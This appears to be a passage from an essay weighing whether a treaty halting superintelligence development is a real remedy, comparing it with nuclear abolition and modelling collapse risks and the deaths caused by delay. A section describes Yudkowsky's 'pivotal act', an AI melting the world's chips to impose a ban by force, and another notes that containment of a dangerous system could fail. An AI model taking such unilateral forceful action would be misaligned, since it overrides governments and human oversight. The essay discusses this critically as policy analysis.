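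Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". On this account, China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chip production. It accepts that its models may lag until then and focuses on using AI in factories and the wider economy, where it already has strengths. If this is right, China may not be racing to superintelligence in the way many Americans assume, and might give up less by agreeing to a ban on it. But this is an outsider's interpretation, and a government content to follow could change its mind if the leading country stopped.

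The United States has never publicly proposed a mutual, verified halt to China. When Amodei claimed in January that authoritarian countries would keep going, he was predicting how they would respond to an offer that nobody had made. China might refuse a halt, or accept and cheat. But Trump refused before China gave any answer, so for now the American government is also among those that will not stop.

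## Whether a halt solves the problem or postpones it

If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop, they and every government after them would have to keep refusing to build superintelligence for as long as anyone was able to build it. Alignment seems different because researchers would only have to find a method once. Someone who thinks AI is a special case can therefore accept that a halt would work this year and next, but still argue that it only postpones the danger and that only alignment would end it.

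This defends the contrast better than a forecast about China does, because it would hold even if every government kept its word today. But it sets a new standard for what counts as a solution, and nuclear disarmament has to meet that standard too.

### Nuclear abolition has no end date either

Jonathan Schell, an American writer who argued for nuclear abolition for decades, worked through the same difficulty in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He imagined a council with the power to do whatever would save humanity from nuclear weapons. The council orders every weapon destroyed, but countries could rebuild them, perhaps within months. It then orders the destruction of the weapons factories and of the factories that make those factories, which might destroy much of the world's economy. Countries could still rebuild everything within a few decades. Finally the council burns the blueprints, but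 people draw them again. The danger comes from knowledge of physics, so to remove it by technical means alone, the council would have to "disarm matter itself".

Schell still thought nuclear abolition worth pursuing. His 2010 essay in The Nation, *Reaching Zero*, divides the work into two parts. Getting rid of the weapons would take a limited time, but the system that keeps them from coming back, which he considered harder, "must be built to last forever". Since countries can in principle reverse any technical ban, he hoped that abolition would become a moral change like the end of slavery. That precedent is mixed, because no country's law now permits slavery but millions of people still work under force. A ban on superintelligence would fail if it were violated on anything like that scale.

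Disarmament does provide time. Peace Calendar's review of Schell's later book *The Abolition* explained that annihilation is moments away when missiles are on alert, but months or years away when there are no warheads. Schell also thought that countries without warheads could deter a cheat because they could rearm too. A letter to The New York Review of Books defended this idea as the heart of the book after the magazine's critic overlooked it. The critic had complained that Schell demanded an agreement between the superpowers without explaining who would preserve it or how.

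A halt on AI would provide time in the same way, and dismantling chip factories would provide more of it than switching off data centres. Rearmament would not work as a deterrent, though. If one country secretly rebuilt its bombs, others could rebuild theirs and return to the old stand-off. But a second superintelligence would not protect anybody from one that a country had built in secret and couldn't control, so other governments would have to stop the project before it succeeded.

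A halt on AI also has an advantage over nuclear disarmament. Schell's council could not erase physicists' knowledge of how a bomb works, but nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence. A halt that covered research might keep anyone from learning how for a while, though better training methods would make the halt harder to enforce.

Other remedies that people call solutions also need upkeep. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell again. People still say the world solved the ozone problem, even though governments have to keep watching for violations. Limits on fossil fuels may eventually need less upkeep, because few people will want to dig up coal once other energy is cheaper. The need for permanent upkeep therefore separates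 AI from climate change, but not from nuclear weapons, which people also describe as a danger with a known solution.

Alignment may not be permanent either. An alignment method would remain known once someone had found it, but a method that works on one generation of AI might fail on the next. Developers would have to show that the method worked for each new kind of system.

### A halt that might collapse

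A halt doesn't have to last for ever if researchers use it to learn how to build safely. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that 20 years of research would reduce this to 2%. Suppose also that the halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It then survives all 20 years with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If it collapses, assume for now that somebody builds superintelligence at the original risk of 20%. The total risk is

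0.67 × 2% + 0.33 × 20% ≈ 8%.

So a halt that fails one time in three still removes more than half of the danger. Most of the remaining risk comes from the collapses. Halving the yearly chance of collapse would reduce the total risk to about 5%, while research good enough to remove the final 2% would reduce it only to about 7%.

The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because researchers would keep what they had learned before a collapse. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, and a collapse leaves the world with whatever risk remains at that point, the total risk is about 4%.

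But a collapse could also leave the world in more danger than before. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) warns that chips and training methods may keep improving during a pause. Developers could then make explosive progress once the pause ended, before the world had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. Governments that had just watched an agreement break down would probably also trust one another less. The table shows the total risk if a collapse leads to a more dangerous race, and if the research achieves less than hoped.

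| Risk after 20 years of research | Total if a collapse brings a 20% risk | If it brings 40% | If it brings 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 20% (no progress) | 20% | 27% | 33% |

If the research goes well, the halt reduces the total risk unless a collapse brings a risk above about 56%. If the research only halves the danger, a collapse that doubles the danger cancels the benefit. If the research achieves nothing, the halt can't reduce the total risk, and increases it whenever a collapse makes the race worse. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and 2% a year is a guess about the politics of the next two decades. But the table shows that a supporter of a halt has to defend the claims that research will progress and that a collapse won't be much worse than never having stopped.

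A halt with no end date and no accompanying research would only postpone the danger. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and would almost certainly fail eventually. The same calculation would apply to a world without nuclear warheads. Even so, the average delay would be 50 years, which is longer than the average person now alive has left to live.

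### What researchers could do with the time

Whether a halt reduces the risk or only postpones it depends on what researchers can learn while nobody builds more capable AI. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If he is right, his argument against stopping in 2023 is a reason to think that stopping now would be productive, as long as researchers kept access to today's models, which MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

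Safety research could still stall after some years under a halt. A system far beyond human ability might fail in ways that no current model does, and researchers would have no such system to study. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a full system but before they deploy it widely. In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and then very slow. His policy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would therefore be to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and pause there.

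Bostrom's plan would put the pause where researchers could learn most, but it would ask developers to stop when the reward for going on was largest, and to contain a dangerous system while they studied it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that containment could fail. Bostrom also assumes, but hasn't shown, that safety research would advance quickly during the pause. If it didn't, the world would have a dangerous system and no better idea of how to make it safe.

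Timing also matters politically, because Bostrom notes that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. A leading company could avoid this without a treaty by using some of its lead to pause and work on safety. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but the pause would end when a competitor caught up, and he admits that leads are now a few months long.

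Estimates of how much time researchers need differ widely. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI helping them. In the example above, where 20 years of research cut the risk to a tenth, two years would cut it only from 20% to about 16%. To reach 2% in two years, research would have to go ten times as fast. The companies that plan to automate alignment research hope for a speed-up of that kind, but nobody knows whether they will get it.

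### Why alignment needs politics too

Suppose the technical route succeeds, and a company publishes a method that makes superintelligence safe. Other developers might still skip it because it slowed them down, or apply it badly. Someone who wanted a weapon might leave it out on purpose. One safe system doesn't make the others safe, so people would have to prevent anyone from building an unaligned superintelligence for as long as it was possible to build one. The defence of the contrast counted this need for permanent prevention against abstention, but alignment has it too.

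Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that the first aligned AI should perform a "pivotal act" that prevented anyone from building an unaligned one. He illustrated this with an AI that melts all the world's advanced chips. Whoever controlled the AI would settle a political question by force, imposing a worldwide ban without asking any government, and the AI would have to keep enforcing the ban as people built new chips.

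A milder answer is that well-built AI will defend people against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Amodei expects it to be among the best tools for doing so. That seems plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software before attackers find the flaws. It seems less plausible for an engineered virus, because an attacker may need to release it only once, while defenders have to produce and distribute a vaccine. Nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage overall.

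Amodei also thinks companies will copy one another's safety practices without a law, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work among companies that compete for the same researchers, but it would have much less influence on a military laboratory or a company whose staff didn't care about safety.

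Better safety techniques can encourage someone to take a risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers the world faces while it waits. In this model, a risk of a few per cent can easily be worth taking for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Someone who would have waited at a 50% risk might therefore launch if a new technique cut it to 10%, and the world would then face a 10% risk from superintelligence instead of none.

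So the technical remedy also needs a political one. Governments would have to require alignment and catch developers who ignored the rule. They would also need inspectors who could tell an aligned system from an unaligned one. Alignment would still make the politics easier, because companies and states could have most of what they wanted from AI and would have less reason to break the rule than to break a ban.

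### The people who would die during a delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases has to count similar deaths and lost economic growth as harms of waiting.

Bostrom gives the most quantitative version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could reverse ageing and cure the diseases that kill most of them. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

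His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. If building it had a probability x of killing everyone, it would still increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

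A temporary halt calls for a different calculation, because waiting makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, and research reduces the risk of disaster at a rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk from 20% to 2% in 20 years, r is about 0.115. The formula then gives a risk of 17%, and research would lower the risk to that level in about 15 months. By this calculation, a 20-year halt is far too long. It would lower the risk of disaster by 18 percentage points, but 39% of the people now alive would die before the halt ended.

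The result depends heavily on the death rate. Under a constant rate of 1/40, a ten-year-old is as likely to die next year as a ninety-year-old, which greatly exaggerates how many people die early in a delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, or roughly 15% over 20 years. With that rate, the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years and a launch risk of about 6%. In practice the best delay would be slightly shorter, because today's population will die faster as it ages. Keeping the 1/40 rate but assuming that people gain only 20 extra years also gives a delay of more than a decade.

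Even after this correction, supporters of a halt can't dismiss his argument, because around 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year halt. But the corrected argument favours a halt of about a decade over building as fast as possible, at least if research makes steady progress.

Medical advances could make an even longer delay the best choice. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, available soon, that reduces age-related decline by 90%. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than during a ten-year wait today. He thinks such a treatment could come from ordinary research or from specialised AI, which a ban on superintelligence could still allow.

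Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive, although extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work. He had himself found in 2003 that, once future generations are counted, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

Häggström's other objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that most people don't want to maximise their expected years of life. He suspects they would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom might reply that dying patients have not consented to a halt either, and he argues that people who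 are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. But the two cases differ somewhat, because a halt leaves the patients with the disease they already have, while a launch exposes billions of healthy people to a new danger.

### The power needed to enforce a ban

Some of the harm from a halt would come from enforcing it. Bostrom fears that governments would create a strong system of control to maintain a pause, and that this would push the world toward totalitarianism. A government that banned civilian AI work but exempted its military could end up with AI that was designed for destruction, subject to less public oversight, and more likely to be used to seize power.

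A treaty without military exemptions would avoid some of these dangers, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to become permanent by accident. If it worked, development would stop everywhere. The officials in charge might intend to launch but postpone it each time it came due, and each new generation of leaders could be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. If a halt is meant to be temporary, the conditions for ending it therefore matter as much as the conditions for starting it.

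How much power governments would need to enforce a ban depends on what inspectors have to watch. Counting chips in large data centres resembles inspecting nuclear plants, which has not made any country totalitarian. Searching homes and personal computers would take far more power, and a ban might require it if dangerous training eventually needed only a few chips. That risk grows with time, so twenty years of enforcement is easier to accept than a century.

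But building superintelligence would concentrate power too. A company or government with an obedient superintelligence could have far more power than any inspectorate, and governments would still need inspectors to find anyone building unaligned systems. Critics of a ban therefore have to compare the dangers of its inspections with these dangers, rather than with the freedoms people have today.

### Whether a costly remedy is still a known one

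Governments would lose the most from giving up warheads. Schell thought America's arsenal had no sensible purpose except to deter other countries' nuclear weapons, and abolition would remove those too. A weaker country, such as North Korea, might lose more, because its bombs also protect it against America's conventional forces. Disarmament would not take food, heating or medicine away from ordinary people, though they would lose whatever protection deterrence gives them. In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell complained that experts listed the conditions for disarming without counting the dangers of staying armed. He wanted them to compare the two at every step.

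A country that stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow would soon be unable to feed itself or keep its hospitals open. Abstaining from superintelligence would instead mean never getting its benefits, and the cures alone might be worth more than anything people would lose by disarming.

None of this means the remedy is unknown. A patient who refuses to have an infected leg amputated may be making a reasonable choice, but still knows what would stop the infection. Similarly, someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence would lead to too many deaths has a reason to oppose it, but can't also say that nobody knows what would remove the danger.

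A permanent ban on superintelligence is hardly a solution if it does as much harm as it prevents. In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. On that assumption, never building it would be worse for people now alive than building it at a 90% risk of killing them all. Anyone who accepts this calculation can deny that a permanent ban solves anything. The calculation is a much weaker objection to a halt of ten or twenty years, and it gives people who doubt the 1,400-year assumption no reason to oppose even a permanent ban.

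Nobody knows how much the world would give up by halting advanced AI. That depends on how much narrow AI can do for medicine and on whether the halt would hold. The cost of giving up fossil fuels was also very uncertain until solar panels and batteries became cheap. Before then, people argued about whether the world could afford to stop burning carbon, but they didn't say that nobody knew how to stop climate change.
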